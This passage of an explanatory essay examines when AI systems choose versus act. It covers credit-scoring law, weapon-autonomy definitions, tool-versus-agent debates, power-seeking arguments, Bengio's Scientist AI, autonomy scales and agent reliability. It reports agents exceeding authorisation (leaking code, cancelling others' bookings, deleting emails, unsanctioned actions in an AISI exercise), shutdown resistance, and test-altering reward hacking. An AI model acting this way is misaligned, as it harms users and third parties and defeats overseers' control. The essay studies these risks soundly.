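The Court concluded that when a lender draws strongly on the score, producing the score is "in itself" a decision. It had been unclear whether a score could be a decision at all, and the Court relied on the lenders' behaviour to settle this. As a Verfassungsblog commentary (2023) points out, nobody disputed that refusing credit was the right type of decision or that SCHUFA's scores were automatic.

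The Court also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score under the rules for automated decisions. The bank might have to explain its refusal, but it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, so OQ couldn't get the explanation from either of them. After the ruling, an agency in SCHUFA's position may produce such scores only under an exception, such as the person's explicit consent or a national law with suitable safeguards. The safeguards must at least let the person get a human involved, express a view and contest the result.

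This second argument is about protecting people and doesn't depend on what deciding is. A score isn't a choice in the sense used so far, since calculating a probability of repayment doesn't compare lending with refusing. It also fails the test for tool calls, because nothing would happen to OQ's application if everyone at the bank went home. But the Court considered what lenders do with the score, which corrects a weakness in that test. This approach covers an owner who approves everything without reading, at least where the consequences are serious enough, as they presumably aren't when an appointment is moved to Friday.

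It is less clear how strongly a lender has to rely on a score. A bank might refuse everyone with a low score because it obeys the score, or because its staff looked into each case and happened to agree, and the refusal rate would be the same either way. One could tell these apart by changing some scores and leaving the rest of the file the same, much as researchers steer a network to see whether its choice follows. If the refusals followed the changed scores even when the rest of the file clearly contradicted them, the staff would be adding very little.

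The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats recommendations and decisions as separate kinds of output. Its definition of an AI system covers software that infers from its input how to generate "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". Any of these is enough, so a company can't avoid the definition by calling its software's output a recommendation. The difference matters more in the Act's strict rules for high-risk AI, which exempt some systems in sensitive fields if they only do a preparatory task and don't materially influence the outcome. That exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so one that produces SCHUFA scores could not qualify.

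### Selecting a target and engaging it

In weapons policy, choosing means selecting a target and acting means attacking it. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. "Selecting" here means settling on what to attack, so it is much closer to a decision than to selection in the broad sense that includes a coin toss.

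The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that these definitions depend on the operator's role, not on the weapon's sophistication. A sophisticated missile that steers itself to a ship an officer chose is semi-autonomous, while a crude device that fires at anything warm may be autonomous. The 2023 text replaced the 2012 version's "human operator" with "operator", but Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the new text still defines an operator as a person.

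A weapon can count as autonomous even if somebody is watching it. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the Pentagon's definition includes operator-supervised systems, which select and attack targets unless a person overrides them. The reply that goes out at five unless its owner cancels it works the same way.

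The word "and" in the definition also matters. A U.S. Senate bill would instead cover any weapon that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention. Read literally, the two definitions classify weapons as follows.

| Weapon | Directive 3000.09 | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| An operator selects a ship and the missile steers itself there | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
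| Built-in software identifies possible targets, and an operator selects one and fires | Not autonomous | Autonomous |
| The weapon selects and attacks, and an operator can override it | Autonomous | Autonomous |

The bill's wording would cover many guided missiles that few people think of as making decisions. The directive's wording has a different problem, with groups of targets. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security article, notes that an operator may select a "discrete group of potential targets" and that it is unclear how the Pentagon interprets this. If an officer selects a column of vehicles and the drone determines which one to hit, both have made a selection.

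On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 wording is still the best guide to US policy on this point.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April without announcing it. According to the report, people now initiate actions, but the doctrine anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational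 decisions. This is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice and those passages of the doctrine concern the future.

The Pentagon is also setting up an organisation for such weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date the new command would begin operating. The command's mission is to build and sustain unmanned systems on a large scale. An unmanned system isn't necessarily autonomous in the directive's sense, because a remote operator can select every target.

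Software that never fires a weapon may be the harder problem. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argues that the Pentagon should also treat software as a weapon system if it runs the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Suppose such a program lists forty targets and an officer approves each one after a few seconds. Under the directive, the officer selected the targets. The reasoning in the SCHUFA case has no legal force here, but it suggests asking how often officers reject a target and whether they would notice if the program had listed the wrong building.

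## Do machines that choose tend to become machines that act?

Changing one setting can turn a program that recommends email replies into one that sends them. When people predict that machines that choose will become machines that act, some mean this kind of handover. Others mean that training makes a system pursue goals, or that a capable system would try to gain more power to act. Each of these claims could be true without the others.

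### Programs that only advise

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, argued that even a very intelligent machine could give advice without acting on it. He was then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell and was criticising the institute, which worried about the goals of future superintelligent machines. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can take that route, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky called such a program a *tool* and contrasted it with an *agent*.

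| Step | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calculate which action would score highest | The same |
| 2 | Show the user that action and its likely results | Carry out the action |

If programmers can separate choosing an action from taking it, they can leave out the instruction to act. Karnofsky thought this separation was possible in nearly all modern software. IBM's Watson, which answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as easily have displayed its top answers with their scores. Karnofsky also saw no reason for a tool to deceive anyone, since it isn't instructed to make people follow its advice.

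The pseudonymous writer Gwern replies in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to agents, partly because people are slow. Suppose the email program drafts a reply in 20 seconds and the owner checks it in 40. Drafting instantly would make the whole process only 1.5 times as fast, because the check would still take 40 seconds. Dropping the check would make it three times as fast. If the program later needs only one second per draft, dropping the check makes the process 41 times as fast, so the temptation to drop it grows as the program gets faster.

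People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where players may consult programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly selected from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Speed matters less when mistakes are expensive. If the owner's time is worth £30 an hour, a 40-second check costs about 33p. When an unchecked reply might wrongly promise £500, the check pays for itself if it catches at least one such promise in 1,500 replies. A firm that thinks only about money will keep the check until wrong promises become rarer than that. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the move to machines that act, but expects the pressure to continue because people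 want results, such as reaching a destination, more than directions for getting there.

Gwern's other argument is that agents learn better because they can choose their own data. The delivery robot, for instance, has to drive to the closed door to learn that it has reopened. Similarly, a medical trial that adapts to its early results can often stop with a fraction of the patients a fixed design would need. Gwern adds that an agent can always refrain from acting, so it should never do worse than a tool. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and that it doesn't lose too much while learning this.

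Karnofsky had anticipated the point about data. A tool can recommend what data to collect, and its programmers can remove steps of human review once those steps have proved reliable. That would preserve many of the benefits, but it would also gradually give the tool the power to act, much as Gwern predicts.

Part of Gwern's case depends on a very broad idea of action, which includes *attention*, the mechanism by which a neural network gives some parts of its input more weight than others. Attention has greatly improved language models, but it changes nothing in their surroundings. Its success shows that selection inside a network is useful, but is weak evidence on whether the network should be able to send emails.

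Karnofsky also considered the objection that people would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He thought that programmers in such a hurry would also ignore any theory of safe goals, so the remedy would be security measures to stop them. He may be right about the remedy, but his answer doesn't show that people will stick to tools.

### What firms have done so far

Large firms are giving software more power to act. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, conducted between 4 May and 8 June. McKinsey defined agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a task on their own. Among respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent said that theirs was scaling agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Scaling meant that the organisation had gone beyond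 experiments and pilots in at least one part of the business. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at about 22 per cent.

Agents are still much less common than software that mainly answers. Across organisations of all sizes, 47 per cent of respondents said theirs was scaling chatbots, while about 20 per cent said the same of agents. The survey also doesn't show how much the agents may do without approval. A firm whose staff confirm every payment counts the same as one whose agents pay suppliers unsupervised, so the 40 per cent is better evidence that firms are buying agents than that they have stopped checking them.

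Some effects have arrived more slowly than firms expected. In 2025, 32 per cent of respondents predicted that AI would reduce their organisation's workforce in the coming year, but in 2026 only about half that share reported a reduction. About one in five now say that the cost of running AI limits how much they use it. Michael Chui of McKinsey, quoted by IT Brief Australia on the 2025 survey, warned that agents were "not yet widespread" and that firms usually had them in only one or two functions.

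Thirty-seven per cent of respondents attributed some of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as the year before. This figure covers every kind of AI and doesn't distinguish small effects from large ones, so it can't show that agents don't increase profits. But if agents already gave firms the economic advantage that Gwern describes, one might expect the share to have risen as large firms adopted them. Still, 80 per cent of respondents told Tinkoff and colleagues that AI had made them more productive, and 32 per cent said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with coding agents.

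People, at least in large firms, tend to give choosing systems the power to act, and most are doing so before they can show a profit from it. This supports Gwern's prediction about the direction of change more than his explanation for it. Expected gains and the fear of falling behind may be enough to explain the change.

### Training that rewards results

Butlin argued in 2022 that certain kinds of training give a program a goal. Connecting it to a mail server doesn't, and in his view neither does *supervised learning*. One of his examples is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that was trained this way. It received an image, assigned a probability to each of 1,000 labels, and then received the correct label. Its answer had no effect on which image came next, so it could not learn to give one answer in order to set up a later one.

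In reinforcement learning, a system's output affects its next input, and the reward may come many steps later. To do well, the system has to learn which outputs put it in a position to earn rewards. A common method adds one term to the delivery robot's formula:

Q ← Q + α(r + γQ′ − Q)

Here Q′ is the stored value of the best action available next, and γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the email program earns no reward for asking a customer which days suit her, and a reward of 10 for then booking an appointment. Both actions start with a stored value of 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9.

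| Conversations so far | Value of asking | Value of booking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |

The first conversation raises only the value of booking. In the second, asking leads to a situation that already has some value, so part of that value passes back to asking. The value of asking eventually approaches 9, although asking itself never earns a reward. Butlin calls an output *instrumental* when a system produces it because it contributes to good results later. He argues that a system becomes an agent, with goals, when its training is sensitive to such contributions.

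Butlin's definition is stricter than the one used so far. It excludes Torres Quevedo's chess machine, which learned nothing. It also excludes most systems that learn which option brings the most reward but whose choices don't affect the situation they face next. The delivery robot with its two routes is roughly in this position. Whether a system meets the definition also depends on its history. If engineers used supervised learning to train a network to copy every move of a reinforcement learning agent, Butlin would not count the copy as an agent.

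Language models usually go through both kinds of training. They first learn to predict the next token of existing text. Butlin concludes that this stage doesn't produce an agent, because the text supplies the right answer each time and the model's prediction doesn't change what comes next. He says the way people use the models obscures this, because a model writing a long reply does read its own earlier words.

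Developers then often train the model on the outcomes of tasks. It might make dozens of tool calls while repairing a program and receive a reward only if the program passes its tests. Opening the right file early changes what the model reads later and makes the reward more likely. This meets Butlin's conditions, so a model with enough such training is an agent by his standard.

Training on people's ratings of single replies is harder to classify. Each reply gets one score and the exchange may end there, so it looks like a choice with no later steps. But the model writes the reply token by token, and every token affects the next. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, a nonprofit that computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI, argues that training an assistant to please people amounts to training it to "care" about the consequences of its outputs.

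LawZero also disputes the idea that predicting text is harmless. Its *Goals Without Authors* argues that a model that learns to imitate the people who wrote its training text can pick up goal-directedness, good and bad, because some of them were expressing goals. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could imitate agents after learning only to predict text. Butlin could answer that such a model is like the supervised copy, but a copy that sent a customer's money to the wrong account would do about as much harm as an agent that did.

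The distinction is still useful for predicting what a system will do. A system trained to copy mostly does what the people or systems it learned from would have done. Training on outcomes can also strengthen methods that nobody demonstrated or wanted. For example, a coding model that alters the tests instead of fixing the program earns the same reward, unless somebody has guarded against this.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the bolder claim that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not anyone wants that. Butlin's argument supports this for long tasks in which early steps affect later ones, but not for effectiveness in general. AlexNet could have become much better at labelling pandas without learning to influence anything. Developers decide which tasks to train on, and even a model with goals can act only through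 the tools people have connected to it.

### More power for almost any goal

A capable agent might try to get more tools than people have given it. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made an influential argument for this in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed a similar one. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues cite both in arguing that self-preservation and power-seeking are likely to emerge whatever goal an agent starts with.

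1. An agent selects actions according to how well they serve its goal.
2. Money, computing power, access to tools and continuing to run are useful for almost any goal.
3. A sufficiently capable agent will work this out.
4. So it will try to obtain them, unless doing so costs more than it gains.

More power to act helps an agent with almost any goal, because it gives the agent more plans to choose from. Suppose each plan achieves the goal to some degree between 0 and 1, with every degree equally likely. The best of *n* plans then achieves it to a degree of n/(n + 1) on average, so an agent can expect 0.5 with one plan, 0.75 with three, and 0.9 with nine. These averages are the same for any goal that fits this description.

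The same calculation shows where the argument is weak. Going from nine plans to nineteen raises the average only from 0.9 to 0.95. If the agent risks losing more than that by asking for access or taking it, it does better with what it already has. A program whose only goal is to move one appointment by five o'clock has little use for a data centre. The argument is strongest for agents with open-ended goals and low-risk ways of gaining power, and what holds for "most goals" may not hold for the limited goals that developers usually set.

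Karnofsky objected to step 1, saying that Omohundro's paper assumed an advanced AI would be an agent. A program that only scores and displays routes has no use for more computing power of its own. This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence alone leads to a desire for power, but it is less reassuring now that developers train models on the outcomes of long tasks.

A tool that only recommends plans might still recommend putting itself in charge. *Tools want to become agents* considers a case in which an owner asks a tool for the best plan her resources allow. Those resources include the tool, which may be faster and more capable than anyone else available, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. The title exaggerates, because the tool doesn't have to want anything for this to happen. The owner would have to accept the plan, but she has some reason to, since she asked for the best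 one.

Experiments offer some support for the argument about power, but the evidence is hard to interpret. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which AI systems resisted being shut down before they had completed their objectives. Step 2 predicts this, since a system that has stopped running can't finish its task. But the paper also says that language models may learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation from the text they read. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could arrange for another system to finish the task after the shutdown. Resistance that served only the task should then disappear, while resistance that imitated human fear might not.

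### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In response to these risks, Bengio proposes building an AI that only answers questions. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues say that agency has three "pillars", each a matter of degree: *affordances* (what a system can do in the world), *goal-directedness* (preferring some outcomes to others), and *intelligence*. They think humans would lose control only to a system with all three. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could only report probabilities.

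The system would form many theories that explain its data, weight each by how well it fits the data and how simple it is, and average their predictions. Suppose two theories are equally plausible, and one gives a proposed action no chance of causing harm while the other gives it a 40 per cent chance. The system would estimate the chance of harm at 20 per cent. An ordinary network might use only the first theory and rate the action as safe. Because of this caution, Bengio and colleagues also want to use the system as a *guardrail*, which blocks another AI's action when the estimated probability of harm is above a set limit.

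The 2026 paper turns this outline into a mathematical argument about the Predictor, the part that makes predictions. Before training, software would rewrite most documents as records of who said what. "The bridge is safe" would become "the engineer wrote that the bridge is safe", and the Predictor would have to estimate separately whether the bridge is safe. This rewriting is meant to stop the Predictor from simply repeating what people say, including about their own goals.

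Training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning it never rewards the Predictor for what happens after somebody uses its predictions. The Predictor can forecast that a warning will cause a bank run, but it is never rewarded for causing or preventing one. This removes the feature that Butlin thinks turns a learner into an agent.

Bengio and colleagues then ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Their main result, under stated conditions, is

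probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the maximum share of dangerous Predictors among all possible Predictors that fit the training objective equally well. C is the factor by which training might increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider require many wrong answers that fit together. If a harmful plan needs the guardrail to make 20 separate mistakes, and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of occurring, the chance of all 20 is one in 10²⁰. But the mistakes might not be independent, because a single hidden goal inside the network could produce all of them. They reply that networks with such a goal should be rare too, and that consequence-invariant training gives no signal that would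 favour them. That is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it. They argue that C and R are small but have not measured either in a real system.

Much engineering also remains. The paper specifies what the software that rewrites documents must achieve but doesn't provide a finished method. Bengio told Wiblin in an interview recorded in April 2026 that the next year or two would require much more engineering and computing power. LawZero had by then raised about $35 million, while a model on the scale of those built by the leading companies would cost billions. Wiblin also mentions critics who fear that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter.

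### An adviser in a loop

Even a perfect Predictor could become part of an agent. The software around it would need only a few lines:

```
repeat until the goal is achieved:
    for each possible action:
        ask the Predictor how likely the action is to achieve the goal
    carry out the action with the highest probability
    add the result to what the Predictor is told
```

The Predictor only answers questions, but the complete system is an agent. Karnofsky's tools can also be turned into agents, since anyone who can leave out the instruction to act can also add it, and a tool that gives better advice becomes a more capable agent.

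Bengio and colleagues raised this problem themselves in 2025. They proposed that another copy of the Scientist AI should check each question and answer, and refuse to respond if the risk of harm was too high. But checking each action separately can miss the risk of a long series. If the limit is a 1 per cent chance of harm and each action carries a 0.1 per cent chance, every action passes. Yet if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one harm over 1,000 actions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A guardrail for a loop therefore has to assess the whole series of actions. The 2026 safety argument doesn't cover agents that people build on top of the Predictor.

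The loop does have one advantage over a model that acquired its goals in training, because its goal appears in the code or in the questions, where people can read and change it. If the Predictor really has no goals of its own, people could find out what the system is trying to do by inspecting the loop. That is much harder with a language model that has learned from both human text and rewards.

Bengio now wants to use this advantage. He told Wiblin that there is demand for agents, and that an honest predictor can supply a policy by estimating how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. After the guardrail, LawZero plans to design such an agent with similar safety guarantees. The best-known proposal for an AI that only answers therefore now includes a plan for one that acts, and Bengio's reason is the demand that Gwern predicted.

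The guarantees would apply only to people who keep the safeguards. Bengio acknowledged in the same interview that somebody could remove the guardrail or tell the AI to fend for itself, so he also wants countries to agree on how they develop and use advanced AI.

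## How much autonomy does the power to act add?

A loop and a few tools can turn an adviser into an agent, which people often then call autonomous. They may mean that it works without approval, which is the sense used so far, that it can do a wide range of things, or that it sets its own goals. The owner of the email program can change each of these separately without changing the language model inside it.

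| What the owner permits | Works without approval? | Range of actions | Sets its own goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing messages in folders, unsupervised | Yes | Narrow | No |
| Sending replies and paying refunds, each after her approval | No | Wide | No |
| Sending replies and paying refunds, unsupervised | Yes | Wide | No |
| Proposing projects, such as a newsletter, and carrying out those she approves | No | Wide | To some extent |

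The program can do more each time the owner connects another tool, but it needs less approval only if she stops checking. The newsletter is a borderline case of setting a goal because the program came up with the idea, but did so to help the firm, which is the goal she gave it.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, separate approval from range in a similar way. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and agency as the capacity to form and carry out an intention. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

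### From operator to observer

Feng and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy, each named after the role left to the user. They argue that developers can choose the level, however capable the agent is. To show this, they imagine one agent, with the same model and tools, handling the same request at every level. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

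| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice. The user can request changes but may be unable to take over |
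| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a consequential step confirmed |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the report alone. The user can read its logs and switch it off |

Other scales apply some of these names to the machine. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reviews one in which level 2 is "AI as a consultant", which contributes only when a person asks it to.

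The word "approver" is also misleading. If the email program's owner has to approve every reply, the program is at about level 1, where the agent acts on its suggestions only after the user agrees. It reaches level 4 when it asks only about refunds. The version that sends its replies at five o'clock unless she cancels them doesn't fit the scale neatly. She doesn't have to approve anything, but she can stop individual replies, while a level 5 observer can only switch off the whole agent.

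A higher level of autonomy doesn't always mean much more risk. Feng and colleagues point out that a level 4 agent that needs one click before it can earn money is about as risky as a level 5 agent that needs none. They propose that independent bodies issue *autonomy certificates* stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. Developers would have to renew an agent's certificate after adding a tool.

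The proposed test starts with no help from the user and adds more until the agent succeeds. It therefore measures how much help an agent needs, which depends partly on its capability. An agent that normally asks its user many questions, but can succeed without the answers, would score 5.

### An agency profile

The philosopher Leonard Dung thinks agency varies in too many ways for a single scale. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* gives each system a profile with five dimensions, so one system can be more of an agent than another in some respects and less in others.

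- *Goal-directedness*: the system seeks certain states and maintains them when something disturbs them. In a more demanding form, it chooses actions by the value of their likely outcomes, as the planning robot does.
- *Autonomy*: it starts acting without anyone activating it. To score highly, it also has to rely on what it has learned more than on what its designer built in.
- *Efficacy*: it affects the world directly, without a person acting on its output.
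- *Planning*: it makes decisions that depend on each other over a long period, and has learned that some results are useful for reaching later ones.
- *Intentionality*: it acts for reasons. Dung thinks a system does this if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and then endorse or revise them.

Dung's "autonomy" concerns who starts the activity, so it also differs from working without approval. ChatGPT lacks this autonomy because it does nothing until somebody enters a prompt. Dung treats goal-directedness as the basic dimension of agency. A robot that moved entirely at random might need no help to move or to knock things over, but without goals it would not be an agent.

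The table below applies both frameworks to a chatbot without tools, a coding agent that can edit files and run programs, and a thermostat. Dung's remarks about language models support most of the chatbot's scores. The other scores are judgements based on the definitions, and some are debatable.

| | Chatbot | Coding agent | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Low | Medium: it works until the program passes its tests | Minimal: it keeps the room at one temperature |
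| Autonomy (Dung's sense) | None: it waits for a prompt | Low: it waits for a task, then continues alone | Minimal: it switches itself on but learns nothing |
| Efficacy | None: a person has to act on its text | Medium: it changes files directly | High, but only over the heating |
| Planning | Low | Medium: it can order dozens of steps | None |
| Intentionality | Disputed | Disputed | None |
| Level on Feng's scale | 1 | 1 to 5, depending on its settings | About 5 between adjustments |

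The thermostat scores higher than the chatbot on two of Dung's dimensions and reaches the top of Feng's scale, so a system can have a lot of either kind of autonomy while thinking little or not at all. Connecting a chatbot to tools mainly raises its efficacy and doesn't give it beliefs or the ability to reflect on its reasons. Coding agents plan better largely because developers train them on long tasks.

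Dung's account of efficacy gives high scores only to systems that act on the physical world, which is a weakness. An agent that erased a hospital's records would score lower than a robot that vacuumed the hospital's floors.

### A hundred steps without a check

When people stop approving an agent's steps, they lose the chance to catch its mistakes. If an agent gets each step right with probability *r*, its errors are independent, and nobody reviews its work, the probability that all *n* steps succeed is *r*ⁿ.

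| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes 100 steps without an error only 37 per cent of the time. To complete ten times as many steps with the same chance of success, it has to make errors about a tenth as often.

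In this calculation, every error is final. If a check after each step catches 90 per cent of errors, and the agent repeats the steps where it catches one, only about one step in 1,000 stays wrong, and all 100 steps succeed about 90 per cent of the time.

The timing of checks matters too. Suppose a test always detects a mistake but doesn't show where it is. If the agent runs the test only at the end, it has to start again after each failure, and it needs on average 1/0.366 = 2.73 attempts of 100 steps each, or 273 steps. If it runs the test after every ten steps and repeats only the ten that failed, it needs about 111 steps on average.

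Repeating a step works only if the agent can undo the mistake. A coding agent can restore an earlier version of a file, but the email program can't unsend a promise of £500, so actions like that have to be checked before the agent takes them.

Errors may also have a common cause. An agent might misunderstand one task in 100, get every step of it wrong, and make no other mistakes. Its average reliability per step is also 99 per cent, yet it completes 99 per cent of its tasks, however long they are. Repeating steps won't fix the task it misunderstood. The same misunderstanding may also lead it to approve its own work, so a check by a person or a different system is more useful.

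### How long agents work alone

The research organisation METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, of which 31 take a person eight hours or longer. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a METR web page, lists a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR updates the page irregularly and leaves out some models, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

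Success half the time is a low standard for work that nobody reviews. If a model with a 16-hour horizon failed at a constant rate, it would have a 90 per cent chance of success on tasks of about 2.4 hours and a 99 per cent chance on tasks of about 14 minutes. Real failure rates vary, but a firm deciding which tasks to leave unsupervised would need to use a much shorter horizon than the one METR publishes.

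A time horizon also measures how hard a task is, and the model may finish a five-hour task in minutes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, actually runs in each turn, from when it starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Half of the turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The cutoff for the longest one in 1,000 turns rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

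The rise stayed smooth when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models were not the only cause, and that people give agents less autonomy than the models could handle. Users may have come to trust the agent or given it bigger tasks.

By default, Claude Code's users have to approve each action, but they can turn this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had all actions approved automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

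Anthropic suggests that experienced users have replaced approval with active monitoring. That is plausible, but users who approve every step have less need to interrupt, so the interruption rate could rise as they stop doing so, even if they paid less attention overall. The figure also does not show how many users were watching during the 91 per cent of turns without an interruption.

Anthropic also studied nearly a million tool calls by its business customers' software. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of them, and only 0.8 per cent looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic often couldn't see whether anyone reviewed the work later. The data come from one company's models, and because they end in early 2026, they may already understate how long agents run.

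### Going beyond the permission given

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in July 2026 that some agents had acted far outside a cybersecurity exercise. AISI had run the exercise 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report* (2026), published in August. To find the limits of the models' abilities, it gave them internet access and switched off some safety filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and the most serious attempt failed because a person refused to approve what the agent had submitted.

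Ten runs in 122 is about 8 per cent, but this isn't an estimate for ordinary use. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and the public doesn't get these models with their filters off. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid such uses of the internet.

In October, Zhang, Li and colleagues studied more ordinary cases in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026). They built 286 tasks from 44 documented incidents in which agents had exceeded their instructions. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult an online forum. The agent finds the error but also posts the user's confidential code on the forum from the user's account. In every task, the agent could do the job without exceeding its instructions.

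The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three *harnesses* (the software around a model). Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs. Being better at the tasks didn't reduce overstepping, and more reasoning barely changed it, with rates of 19.3 per cent at low effort and 19.1 per cent at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 13.5 per cent in one harness and 18.9 per cent in another, so overstepping doesn't depend on the model alone.

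*SNARE* (2026) reports nearly the same figure, 19.51 per cent, for coding agents given harmless requests. Both studies used tasks designed to bring out this behaviour, so neither figure is an estimate of how often ordinary tasks go wrong in this way. Zhang and colleagues' count also leaves out any unauthorised action they hadn't listed beforehand.

User reports give some idea of what happens outside experiments. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 7.5 per cent of the failures users described involved an agent going beyond its task. Another 4.2 per cent involved taking a consequential step without asking, and 1.2 per cent involved asking unnecessarily. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) found that in 44 of 695 cases, permission for one purpose gradually stretched to others. In 28 of those 44, the agent carried access or authority over into later activities.

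Severe cases may be increasing. ITWeb's *AI risk moves from what agents can see* reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 698 incidents in more than 183,000 conversations that users shared publicly. In its latest analysis, the total has levelled off, but higher-severity incidents have risen from 1.9 to 14.1 per 30 days. People tend to share striking failures, so these counts can't show how often agents fail.

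### Goals of its own, or given goals badly pursued?

An agent that exceeds its permission might have a goal of its own, or it might be pursuing the user's goal badly. According to AISI, its agents were trying to complete the exercise. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls what they did "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). A genie grants the wish but ignores everything the wisher took for granted.

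Most of the reported oversteps by agents serve the task the agent was given. ITWeb describes a man in Melbourne who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked his agent whether it could move him up. The agent had already done so by cancelling the booking of the person at the top of the list. If agents had goals of their own, we would expect their oversteps in different tasks to serve the same end, such as gaining money or avoiding shutdown.

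Some agents lose track of an instruction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and to wait for her approval before doing anything, but it began deleting emails without waiting. *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that her inbox was so large that the software had to condense the text the model was working from, and the instruction to wait seems to have been lost.

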